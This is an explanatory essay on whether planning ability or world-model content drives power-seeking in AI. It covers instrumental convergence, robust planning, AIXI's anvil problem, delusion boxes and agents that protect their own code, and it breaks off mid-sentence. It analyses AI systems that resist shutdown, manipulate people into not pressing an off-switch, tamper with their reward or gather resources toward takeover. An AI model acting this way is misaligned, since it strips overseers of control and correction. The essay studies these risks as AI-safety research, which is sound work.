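# Is planning ability or world modelling what makes power-seeking possible in AI?

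## What the question asks

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means behaviour that gains or keeps power, and power means the ability to bring about many different outcomes. An AI system that copied itself to a second computer, accumulated money, or blocked an attempt to switch it off would be seeking power. Some researchers expect advanced systems to do such things even if nobody gives them power as a goal, and they count this among the main ways people could lose control of the technology. Others think the case for expecting this is weak. Part of the disagreement is about whether a system has to plan or know particular things about the world before it seeks power, or whether ordinary training can produce the behaviour without much of either.

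### Power as a means to other things

An agent (anything that acts, human or machine) pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because reaching it helps with something else. Most of the worry about power-seeking concerns power as an instrumental goal. This worry rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few means, including survival and resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. For example, curing malaria and owning every stamp ever printed are very different goals, but staying alive and having money help with both.

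Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the usual statement of the thesis, which is that some instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

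That wording contains two claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad's doubts about inferring the second claim from the first concern motives. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other things matter too.

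An agent can also fail to seek useful power because it lacks the ability to do so. A faster computer might help AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, win more games, but AlphaGo does nothing to get one. Its models cover only the Go board, as Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that nobody can derive power-seeking from the usefulness of power without assumptions about how the AI makes decisions.

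Bostrom assumes that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would help it. But he defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which covers several abilities. This broad definition works well enough in a forecast about superintelligence, since a superintelligent system would presumably have all these abilities. It is less helpful for the systems people build and test now, which can be strong in one and weak in another.

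The word "power" covers more than rule over people; a full tank of petrol is also power. Carlsmith uses it for whatever helps a wide variety of agents with a wide variety of objectives, and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, separate three notions of power, and Alexander Turner and colleagues have formalised the idea mathematically. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but also finds that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. The claim may therefore predict less than it seems to.

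### Four abilities

A *world model* is information inside a system from which one can predict the result of an action in a given state. A system can have a world model without using it. For example, a delivery robot may carry a complete map of a building but steer by following a line on the floor.

*Counterfactual simulation* means using a world model to work out what would happen if an action were taken. The robot does this if it uses the map to work out where a left or right turn at the lift would lead. Simulation doesn't have to lead to action. When researchers run a climate model under several emission paths, it computes the results of policies that no government has adopted, but it does not select among them.

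*Planning* means simulating several courses of action and choosing one by how well its outcome serves a goal. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, in contrast to someone who pulls a hand off a hot stove. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request has planned in this sense only if it chose that output to promote some objective. Carlsmith allows any algorithm, as long as describing the system as choosing actions by their simulated outcomes is accurate enough to predict its behaviour. By this standard AlphaGo plans but a thermostat does not. Carlsmith leaves open the case of AlphaStar, a program that carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, because good strategy over a long game is not enough to show how the program arrived at it.

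*Time horizon* is how far ahead outcomes can lie and still affect a system's choices. It varies independently of the rest. For example, a chess program that compares all its moves by the position one move later is planning, but with a very short horizon.

Under these definitions, planning includes simulation, so the two are not alternatives. A planner needs simulated outcomes to score, and without scoring and choice, its predictions would not affect what the system does. The question is therefore partly about what a goal and a choice add to simulation. It is also about what the world model covers, since a system can only simulate what its model includes.

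### Policies, rewards and imagined rollouts

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. A *policy* is the rule, however computed, that takes the system from its situation to its action. A *reward* is a number that the system receives after a step, and training adjusts the policy so as to collect more reward in total. The total usually gives later rewards less weight. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, it is

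$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. At γ = 0.9 a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its face value. Near 1, the time horizon is long.

In *model-free* learning, a learner learns directly which actions work well in which situations, while in *model-based* learning it learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to choose actions. A commuter who always takes the second exit because it has gone well before is model-free. A commuter who knows the street plan is model-based, and can find another route the first morning a road is closed.

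Researchers in this field use "imagination" to mean running a learned model to predict what would follow from an action. Philosophers use the word more broadly. *Imagination* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines imagining as representing without aiming at things as they actually and presently are, which includes daydreams, novels and children's games of pretend. Many philosophers add that imagining, unlike believing, does not typically move people to act. Someone who merely imagines a fire, for example, does not fetch water. Imagination in the machine-learning sense involves no mental images or fiction, and engineers build it in specifically so that its predictions will affect what the system does.

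Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how that can work. Their agents play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so many mistakes are irreversible. Before acting, the agent uses a learned model of the game to simulate five steps ahead for each available action. Each simulation is called a *rollout*. Another network, trained to extract useful information from the rollouts, passes it to the policy. These agents solved 85% of levels, compared with less than 60% for a standard model-free agent and 70% for a larger one. When Weber and colleagues replaced the model with a dummy that returned the current screen unchanged, and kept the rest of the agent the same, it did far worse, so the gain came from the simulation rather than the additional network components.

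They also tried a variant closer to conventional planning, which added up the predicted rewards along each rollout, plus an estimate of what would come after, and favoured the action with the highest total. It did about as well as the standard model-free agent when its model was accurate, but its performance collapsed when the model was poor. The agent that had learned to interpret its rollouts coped with both. Agents whose model predicted future screens but no rewards also came close to the full result, after much longer training. Simulating futures can evidently improve action without an explicit score for each one, so the distinction between simulation and planning is less clear in trained networks than in theory.

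The best-known systems of this kind are the Dreamer agents, which practise inside a learned world model. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, describes this method as now standard in model-based reinforcement learning. The newest version on Hafner's list of key papers is Dreamer 4. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained its world model on a fixed set of recordings of the video game Minecraft. They then taught the system to predict the actions and rewards in the recordings, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts from the world model alone. The agent obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without any practice in the real game.

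Two features of Dreamer help distinguish the abilities. First, *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) explains that these agents train a policy in imagined rollouts instead of planning at each step, so the finished policy can act without simulating. Second, the time horizon is longer than the rollouts, because a separate part of the network estimates the rewards beyond a rollout's end. Dreamer 4 has a discount factor (γ) of 0.997, so a reward 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much. A reward 20,000 steps away counts for practically nothing, so a system that completes a task of that length must be guided by something nearer than the end.

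### A robot and a spare battery

Suppose a cleaning robot picks up a spare battery before it starts work. With the battery it can reach more rooms, work longer and recover from more mishaps, so it has gained a little power. At least four mechanisms could produce this act. An engineer may have written a rule telling the robot to take a battery before leaving. The robot may have formed the habit through model-free training, because trips with a spare battery earned more reward. It may have learned to copy other robots that took batteries. Or it may have simulated the job with and without a spare and chosen the option with the better result.

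On an ordinary day nobody could tell these robots apart by watching. They come apart when something changes:

| What moves the robot | The job takes two minutes, so a spare is dead weight | The shelf holds a fuel cell, which the robot has never met, and no battery |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Takes the battery | Leaves without a spare |
| Rewarded habit | Takes the battery, until further training wears the habit away | Probably leaves without a spare |
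| Imitation | Does what the other robots did before short jobs | Probably leaves without a spare |
| Plan | Leaves the battery | Takes the fuel cell, if its world model covers what fuel cells do |

The table understates what a habit can do. If training included plenty of short jobs, the robot could have learned to skip the battery before those without simulating anything. A habit learned from varied enough training matches a plan in every situation the training covered, so only a new kind of situation will distinguish the two. A robot trained the way Dreamer is would blur the distinction further, because it would have learned its habit from simulated trips.

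All four robots seek power, if the term covers any behaviour that gains power. But power-seeking is instrumental only when it happens *because* power helps with some further goal, and the robots differ in how the usefulness of batteries explains their behaviour. The planning robot takes the battery because its own simulation showed a better result with one. The robot with the habit takes one because spare batteries led to reward in the past, and the reward reinforced the habit. The robot with the fixed rule takes one because its engineer saw that batteries are useful. The imitator just copies the other robots, and would have copied them as faithfully if they had carried something useless.

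Real systems can be as hard to classify. When OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, the agents learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of a system "discovering" the value of resources, but adds that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the agents.

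Time horizon also matters in the battery case, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each step of work. One battery lasts 100 steps and two last 200, but fetching the spare uses up the first 10. Without the spare, the discounted total is (1 − γ<sup>100</sup>)/(1 − γ); with it, the total is (γ<sup>10</sup> − γ<sup>200</sup>)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the robot gets 10.0 points by starting work at once and 3.5 by fetching the battery first. At Dreamer 4's value of 0.997, it gets 86.5 and 140.7. The two options are equal at a γ of about 0.983. The robot's knowledge and planning skill are the same in all these cases. Model-free training rewards habits according to the same totals, so a long horizon can favour gathering resources even in a system that never plans.

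### Necessary, sufficient and contributing conditions

Claims about what power-seeking requires vary in strength. A *necessary* condition must be present for the behaviour to occur. A *sufficient* condition guarantees that it occurs. A *contributing* condition is neither necessary nor sufficient, but makes the behaviour more likely or more flexible.

Planning is not necessary for taking a battery, since three of the four robots take one without planning. It is not sufficient either, since a planner leaves the battery on the shelf if its γ is 0.9 or if its world model omits the fact that batteries run down. Carlsmith describes a larger-scale case in which an AI running an electrical grid plans strategically to send electricity to only one of two towns, against its designers' wishes, but never considers a plan that involves gaining power. Because such a system is possible in principle, Carlsmith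 treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, not a conceptual truth. Planning does let a robot find a source of power that neither its training nor its engineer provided for, as with the fuel cell.

A definition of power-seeking can settle the question without anyone noticing. If a system seeks power only when it itself selects power as a means, then planning is necessary, or very nearly, and no experiment could show otherwise. If any behaviour that ends in more power counts, then a fixed rule is enough, again by definition. The disputed cases lie between these two definitions. In them, power-seeking appears in unfamiliar situations, by means that nobody programmed or rewarded, and evidence about real systems can help settle what makes it possible.

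There are four competing views. The planning view is that power-seeking comes from searching for plans that still work when circumstances change. Levinstein and Rushing call power-seeking "fundamentally a feature of planning". The world-model view is that it comes from what a system's world model contains, above all any information about what gaining or losing power would lead to. The several-conditions view, which Carlsmith holds, is that power-seeking requires planning, a goal that power would serve and knowledge of what power does, all together. The fourth view is that reward, imitation or selection can produce power-seeking without planning or a world model.

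## The view that planning is the source

On the planning view, a good planner seeks power because plans often go wrong. Levinstein and Rushing give the example of two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money gives that person more power because their plan still works after a breakdown. Suppose, for illustration, that the bus gets through 90% of the time and a taxi 95% of the time. The traveller without money reaches the airport 90% of the time, and the traveller with money 99.5% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95). Anyone who compares plans by how often they end at the airport will bring the money, even if they don't care about money itself.

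### Three notions of power

Levinstein and Rushing distinguish three things that people call power. *Control of resources* is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work and decisions. *Goal robustness* means being well placed to reach one particular goal whatever happens, like the traveller with taxi money. *Usefulness for many goals* means being well placed to reach any of a wide range of goals, and an observer can use it to help predict what an agent will do without knowing what the agent wants.

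Controlling resources does not help with every goal. The President of the United States controls enormous resources, but the job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or stay out of the newspapers. Money is useful for many goals, but not especially for becoming a Catholic monk.

Levinstein and Rushing claim that an AI with goals will seek robustness, and they illustrate this with chess. Near the end of a game, when few pieces are left, a player can often work out the moves that lead to checkmate. In the opening nobody can look that far ahead, so a good player takes control of the centre and keeps the pieces mobile, because such a position is useful whatever the opponent does. Power in this sense partly makes up for limited foresight, since a player who could see every line of play to its end would not need general advice about the centre.

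On this view, seeking robustness takes four abilities, none of which a robot uses when it carries a spare battery out of habit. The planner has to distinguish the current state of the world from its goal, judge how likely different plans are to fail, work backwards from the goal to the conditions it requires, and break those conditions down into further ones. In the airport case, this last step shows that a bus and a taxi can get stuck in the same traffic but a train can't, so a train ticket protects against delays that taxi money would not.

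That is why Levinstein and Rushing treat power-seeking as a feature of planning, and think that only AIs that plan should count as power-seekers. This is partly true by definition, since they measure an agent's power by how robust its plans are. But their view also includes a claim that could be false, namely that a search for robust plans will find sources of power nobody pointed out, such as the train ticket.

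Levinstein and Rushing also think that an AI can plan robustly without taking resources from people. Their example is an AI whose goal is to calculate π. It might do better to keep a healthy economy producing and improving chips than to seize chip factories. Or it might seed the galaxy with hardy engineered microbes that calculate π, since those could survive disasters that would destroy a giant computer. They conclude that an AI will seek control of resources only if planning robustly for its goal requires it. They put the chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. The π example is only partly reassuring, since keeping a whole economy producing what one AI needs could take a lot of control over people.

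### Searching for what scores well

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a more general version of the view in a long online discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. They mostly discussed whether an AI could become brilliant at science without also pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat any one of his arguments as the main one, but one of them bears directly on planning. In it, he describes the dangerous kind of thinking as a search for an action x whose predicted result, R(x), gets a high score, S(R(x)).

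The rule for scoring plans doesn't have to mention money. If many of the high-scoring plans happen to include getting money, the search will return plans that include it.

As evidence that people work somewhat like this, Yudkowsky points out that they get food in very different environments. Their movements differ each time but the result is the same, so something in them must, in effect, be searching for movements that end in food. Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, uses a similar test in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

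These tests measure behaviour, and Soares says they don't settle what internal mechanism produces it. Bacteria also reach food from many starting points without simulating anything. They keep swimming while the sugar concentration rises and turn when it falls. Yudkowsky allows for cases that fit only loosely, since he thinks humans contain only fragments of the full search procedure. This makes the claim harder to refute, but also somewhat less about planning in the strict sense.

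Some searches also become stronger with more computing power. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, can use it to search more deeply. GPT-3, the leading language model when the two men talked, could not be strengthened this way, and Yudkowsky expected the AI that proved dangerous to be one that could. Later language models can do something similar by working on a problem for longer before they answer.

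### A system that only prints plans

If the danger lies in the search for plans, it should not matter much whether the system can also act. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues this in Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between the two. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans don't work. Wentworth says that most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to get a lot of details right to respect them.

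If a system only printed the top plan on its list, that plan would still be dangerous to follow, even if the system had no wish to carry it out. Raemon considers whether a careful researcher could read the plans and throw out the bad ones. But the researcher might not be able to tell which ones are bad, and would have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

Before this conversation, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had already suggested a kind of plan-printer. He thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the driver a route but does not drive the car. The program he sketched would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome, and report the best action to the user. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) objects that this program would look much like an agent on the inside. It would still need a model of the world,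 a way to pick out plans, and a way to choose its explanations. If it scored explanations by how happy the user ended up, for example, the highest-scoring one might be whatever persuaded the user to take drugs.

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model with no wants, no memory and no plans that outlast a single answer. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would ask further copies of the model for ideas and then run code to carry out each one. The program is a crude agent, and the model wrote it only because it was a good answer. A story can't show that real models would do this, but it describes how a model could go from printing plans to acting on them without a motive, because the best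 plan for a hard task may be to build a system that plans.

The whole argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reaching a hard goal takes a search through many possible plans.
2. A search returns whatever works.
3. Gaining power is part of many plans that work.
4. So a strong search for ways to reach a hard goal will tend to propose gaining power.

### Do hard goals need search?

Yudkowsky defends this premise by comparing a hunter-gatherer with a book of regulations. The book needs an entry for every situation, and reality is too varied for that. A hunter-gatherer can work out what to do in a situation that no author foresaw.

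A commenter under Raemon's post applies the same thought to the plan-printer, using biological research as the example. If, to use invented numbers, each experiment had ten possible outcomes and a project took twenty experiments in a row, a plan that covered every case in advance would have 10<sup>20</sup> branches. An instruction to run each experiment and think about the result is far shorter, but then something has to do the thinking. So for a hard enough task, the plan will have to contain a reasoner, and the plan's safety will depend on what that reasoner is trying to do. The commenter allows that curing cancer might be an exception, if an enormous amount of fast trial and error were enough.

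Ngo, also commenting there, replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it is clearly wrong about chess, and Ngo was willing to grant it for the galaxy. It therefore needs a reason to group curing cancer with taking over the galaxy rather than with chess. One commenter answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo accepted this but asked why the danger should begin at the difficulty of curing cancer, rather than at half or ten times that difficulty.

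Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but suggested that an AI able to build a company with a real product in a competitive industry should be above it. Such an AI would have to outwit its competitors, and it would not take much more for it to realise that it could outwit humans in general. This is plausible, but it doesn't help locate the threshold, so Ngo's question remains unanswered.

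The question matters because Ngo hopes that an AI skilled at science could do a lot of good before anyone builds a more dangerous one. Evolution shaped people to achieve goals in the world and hardly at all to do science, so an AI trained differently might be far better than people at science while being much less of an agent.

One task on Ngo's list, proving the Riemann hypothesis, is now done. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. Ngo had guessed that the argument would fail for this task, and the proof fits that guess. But Claude is a general-purpose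 model, not the specialised mathematical mind that Ngo had described to Yudkowsky, so its success does not show how little agency the task requires. The proof is also weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had told Ngo that theorem-proving might well be possible without agency.

### Does search find whatever works?

Chess engines search far more deeply than any human but, like AlphaGo, seek nothing outside the board. On the board, they do seek power in Levinstein and Rushing's sense, since they try to gain mobility and control of the centre. For a chess engine, x in Yudkowsky's formula ranges only over legal moves and R predicts only positions, so a deeper search only looks further ahead in the game. Search depth alone therefore does not produce the kind of power-seeking that worries people, because the search must also cover a wide range of actions.

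People who hold the planning view tend to agree that a planner's options depend on its world model. A commenter under Raemon's post replied to Ngo that a chess engine behaves well because its programmers can describe its whole search space and confine it there. The commenter argued that a person who simply had to win at chess would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than study the game, and that a general AI with the same task might acquire resources too. Another commenter imagined an AI that advises a human player against a grandmaster and can print any text it likes. Its best advice might be to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, as a hint that somebody knows about an affair. According to *Agents are dangerous*, a general-purpose search is "only limited by its world model". The rival view, that the world model is the source, starts from roughly this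 point.

Narrowing the options works only when someone can say which options are acceptable, which is easy for chess and formal proofs but very hard for running a company.

The alternative is to change how plans are scored. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, describes an AI that rates every plan twice, once on whether there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and once on whether humans will remain in control. The control rating has to cover the whole course of the plan, because if it covered only the end, the AI could take over and hand power back at the last moment. A plan to remove this requirement from its own code would also score badly, so the AI would not choose it.

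A commenter objected to a version of this that involves an off-switch. Suppose the AI would most like nobody to press the switch but, if someone does press it, would rather it work than fail. This AI has no reason to break the switch, but it has a reason to manipulate people into not pressing it. Byrnes replied that the score could penalise manipulation as well. That may be right, but each objection handled this way makes the score harder to specify. Byrnes concedes that it is an open question how the AI should apply a concept such as "humans remain in control" in strange new situations, and that an AI with two aims will make fewer paperclips than one that cares only about paperclips.

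It is also unclear what kind of score an advanced AI would have by default. In *Foom and Doom 2*, Byrnes interprets Yudkowsky as expecting superintelligent systems to behave as though only outcomes mattered unless someone invents a way to prevent it, but a commenter disputes that interpretation. In either case, the premise that a search returns "whatever works" is too broad. A search returns whatever scores well among the options it covers, which amounts to "whatever works" only if the score depends only on outcomes and the options include nearly everything.

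### Does gaining power often work?

Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, objects that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over the world very easily and by many different paths. If it couldn't, a failed attempt might get it switched off before it achieved anything, and an AI that searched accurately over its options would count that risk against the plan. Better planning could therefore make a weak system less inclined to attempt a takeover.

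Pursuing power has drawbacks even when power is easy to get. Levinstein and Rushing describe a great mathematician who would cross the street for ten million dollars but might not spend much of a lifetime getting rich, because that would leave less time for mathematics. They also consider someone who wants a hundred thousand Twitter followers. This person could become famous first, get rich and pay people to follow, learn to write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow. Any of these would work, and the best choice depends on the person's existing skills and resources.

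A commenter on Raemon's post made a more general comparison between an agent solving a problem directly and getting more power first. Solving it directly is better if the agent already has enough resources, but the commenter thinks this is mostly not the case for "anything really worth doing". The commenter is guessing how common such tasks are and offers no count.

Wentworth's ranked list also has the weakness that a real search may not return a typical plan, even if most of the plans that work involve gaining power. As Yudkowsky explains in his reply to Karnofsky, Google Maps does not check all possible routes, and a general AI could not check all possible plans, so the AI's answer would depend partly on which plans its algorithm can generate easily. For a system that learned from human writing, those might be ordinary human plans. Still, a search that ranks plans strictly by their chance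 of success will favour those with something in reserve, as the airport example shows, and a stronger search can find more such plans.

### From a proposal to an act

The conclusion is only that a strong search tends to *propose* gaining power. In Veedrac's story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, so no harm follows.

People who can tell which of two plans is better can also steer the search towards good ones from the start, instead of reading plans at random. Random reading would take about 2,700 years on average if one plan in a million were both effective and harmless and each took a day to check. Steering helps only if the person's judgement is sound, and Raemon's other worry was that a harmful plan might look fine.

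Coding agents already carry out their own best plans, to some extent, without waiting for anyone to approve them, and they pose a problem for the planning view. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* began with the interviewer's surprise at how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become while staying friendly and accepting correction. If capable planning led directly to power-seeking, we would have expected some sign of it by then.

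According to Byrnes, the later stages of training give these models a "thin layer" of consequentialism, a tendency to choose actions by their results. Most of what they do still comes from pretraining, in which they learn to predict human text. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes imagines sealing AIs in a box and leaving them to make open-ended intellectual progress for what would feel like centuries. The influence of pretraining would fade until everything came from selection by results. If Byrnes is right, power-seeking should increase with the share of a system's behaviour that comes from choosing by results, and a model could write excellent plans long before that share was large.

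## The view that the content of the world model is the source

A trading program whose world model treats prices as unaffected by its own orders will never try to corner a market, however well it plans. If its programmers add the fact that very large orders move prices, the program may find that buying up the whole supply is profitable, even though its goal and its planning haven't changed. According to the world-model view, what any system can represent determines whether it seeks power, and which kind.

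The argument is that a planner chooses between actions by their predicted outcomes. An advantage that its model leaves out doesn't affect any predicted outcome, so it can't be the reason the planner chose one action over another. The planner may still gain the advantage by accident, but it won't have sought it.

People who hold the planning view can accept all of this. The world-model view becomes a rival only when it adds that differences in power-seeking among competent planners come mostly from differences in what their world models contain. The natural test is to keep the planning fixed and vary the model. AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is a good subject for theorists to test this on because it plans optimally.

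### An optimal planner without a body

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce AIXI through Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He never has to think about his own brain, because his brain isn't in the game. AIXI stands in the same relation to its environment. At step *k* it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

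The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment. A universal computer *U* runs *q* with AIXI's actions as input, and the output is observations *o* and rewards *r*. AIXI considers every program that fits its experience so far, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. It adds up the rewards from now until a final step *m*. Then it works backwards, finding the best last action for every possible history, the best action before that, and so on to the present. This is planning in the full sense, although no real computer could do it.

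No part of the formula represents the machine that evaluates it. The actions enter *q* from outside, and the "max" at each later step assumes that AIXI will still be there to take the best action.

Suppose a robot running AIXI stands under an anvil that hangs from a rope. The programs it considers can predict that cutting the rope makes the anvil fall and the camera go dark, but none can predict that the fall will stop AIXI from choosing its next action. If cutting the rope seemed to offer slightly more reward, or useful information, AIXI would cut it. This is the *anvil problem*. In Yudkowsky's original version, which *Anvil Problem* reproduces, AIXI and a computable relative of it would sooner or later crush themselves with an anvil out of curiosity. But AIXI explores only when the information might bring more reward, so its formula supports only the weaker claim that AIXI can't count the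 end of its own choices as a reason to avoid the anvil.

AIXI would still seek money, tools or influence over the people who hand out rewards if these led to more reward. Its reward arrives as an input, so its programs can represent anything in the outside world that affects the reward. It has no reason, however, to guard its own hardware. In this case the content of the model determines which kinds of power the planner seeks, but does not stop it from seeking power altogether.

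### Could AIXI learn to dodge?

Punishing AIXI for going near anvils could teach it that anvils overhead mean low reward. But *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue of objections and replies, points out that learning from reward is less reliable when a single act can be fatal. A child who gets a small burn from a hot stove can learn to avoid stoves, but an agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it.

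A speaker in the dialogue suggests a long, careful training phase instead. Engineers would tamper with the hardware in barely safe ways, such as sticking a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. After enough examples, AIXI would learn which hardware changes go with which changes in its behaviour.

Whether that knowledge would protect AIXI depends on how AIXI is defined. If tampering makes the arm do something AIXI did not choose, the ordinary formula records the movement as AIXI's own past action, so AIXI does not learn that its choice was overridden. A redefined AIXI could recalculate what it would have chosen and compare that with what happened. It could then learn that magnets in certain places prevent its choices from taking effect, and infer that an anvil would do so permanently. *Anvil Problem* mentions a repair of this type. If it works, an agent can protect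 its hardware without any concept of itself, because it only needs to learn how outside events affect whether its choices are carried out.

Leaving an agent's hardware out of its world model is also different from leaving out its end. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the mathematics behind AIXI allows an interaction to stop after finitely many steps. If stopping counts as zero reward from then on, an agent that expects 1 point a step for ten more steps loses 10 points by stopping. If each step's reward were 2 points lower, the same ten steps would be worth −10, and stopping would become attractive. So representing its own end does not by itself give an agent a reason to avoid it, because that also depends on whether the rewards it expects are above or below zero.

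In the note announcing the paper (2025), Wyeth reports finding no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an agent inside its own environment, although researchers often repeat the claim. Part of the difficulty is that AIXI considers only environments simple enough for a program to approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not that simple. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI would therefore fall outside the environments the first one considers.

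Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct repair, a version of the agent that treats its actions and observations as products of the same rules. If an adversary chooses the actions, this agent can fail to learn even a world that only returns each action as the next input, though nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. After a technical adjustment to its probabilities, it learns any deterministic world. Wyeth and Hutter prefer *reflective AIXI*, whose hypotheses include machines as powerful as the agent, although it still needs unlimited computation.

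### When the agent's code is part of the world

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined what happens when an AIXI-like planner does have something to lose. They began with an agent that could not die and gave it a *delusion box*, a device for rewriting its own inputs. Reward is one of those inputs, so an agent that maximises reward sets the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does this as soon as it assigns a high enough probability to the box existing. If the agent could expect an average reward of *r* without the box, the probability required is at most 1/(2 − *r*), or two-thirds when *r* is 0.5.

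They then moved the agent's program into the environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. In their simplest case only two programs are possible: the original, and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box give a reward of 0. The agent can still observe the world, but the box supplies its reward, which is 1 for each step the original program stays intact. Its total reward therefore equals the number of steps the original survives. An agent that knows this and maximises reward will behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

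This is a special case, and Ring and Orseau argue for it but do not fully prove it. In their earlier companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment could read the agent's program but not change it. Even then, an agent could in effect die by editing itself into something that no longer pursued its goal.

The case is good evidence that knowing facts about its own code can lead a planner to protect itself. But the results also depended on the agent's goal, which limits the world-model view. An agent that sought knowledge avoided constant use of the box, since made-up inputs would teach it nothing. An agent with some other goal might first look for safety, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could find by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The same knowledge could lead to any of these very different kinds of power-seeking.

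Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Emmy can't hold a complete model of the world in her head, because the model would have to include her head. But a real system needs to know much less than that to protect itself. For a cleaning robot, knowing that "when this computer loses power, the cleaning stops" could be enough.

Self-knowledge can also interfere with planning. Imagine an agent that may take either $5 or $10, and that already knows it will take the $5. To evaluate the alternative, it might ask how likely outcome B is given action A, taking the $10. The usual formula is

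$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}$$

and both numbers on the right are zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons by proofs and takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing. The proof is valid, since a statement about what follows from something that never happens is true whatever it says. A self-model is therefore more than another fact to hand to a planner, because it can change what counts as simulating an alternative. This makes it harder to separate the two abilities than the trading example suggests.

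### Paths from a decision to a reward

Ring and Orseau's comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the model, because the world changed too. Their first agent was immortal, so it was right to ignore death, while the second could die. A cleaner test would keep the world the same and change only the model the agent plans with.

Causal influence diagrams make such a test possible. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and some points stand for the agent's decision *D* and its utility *U*, the quantity it is supposed to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used them to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Such an incentive exists for a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy,

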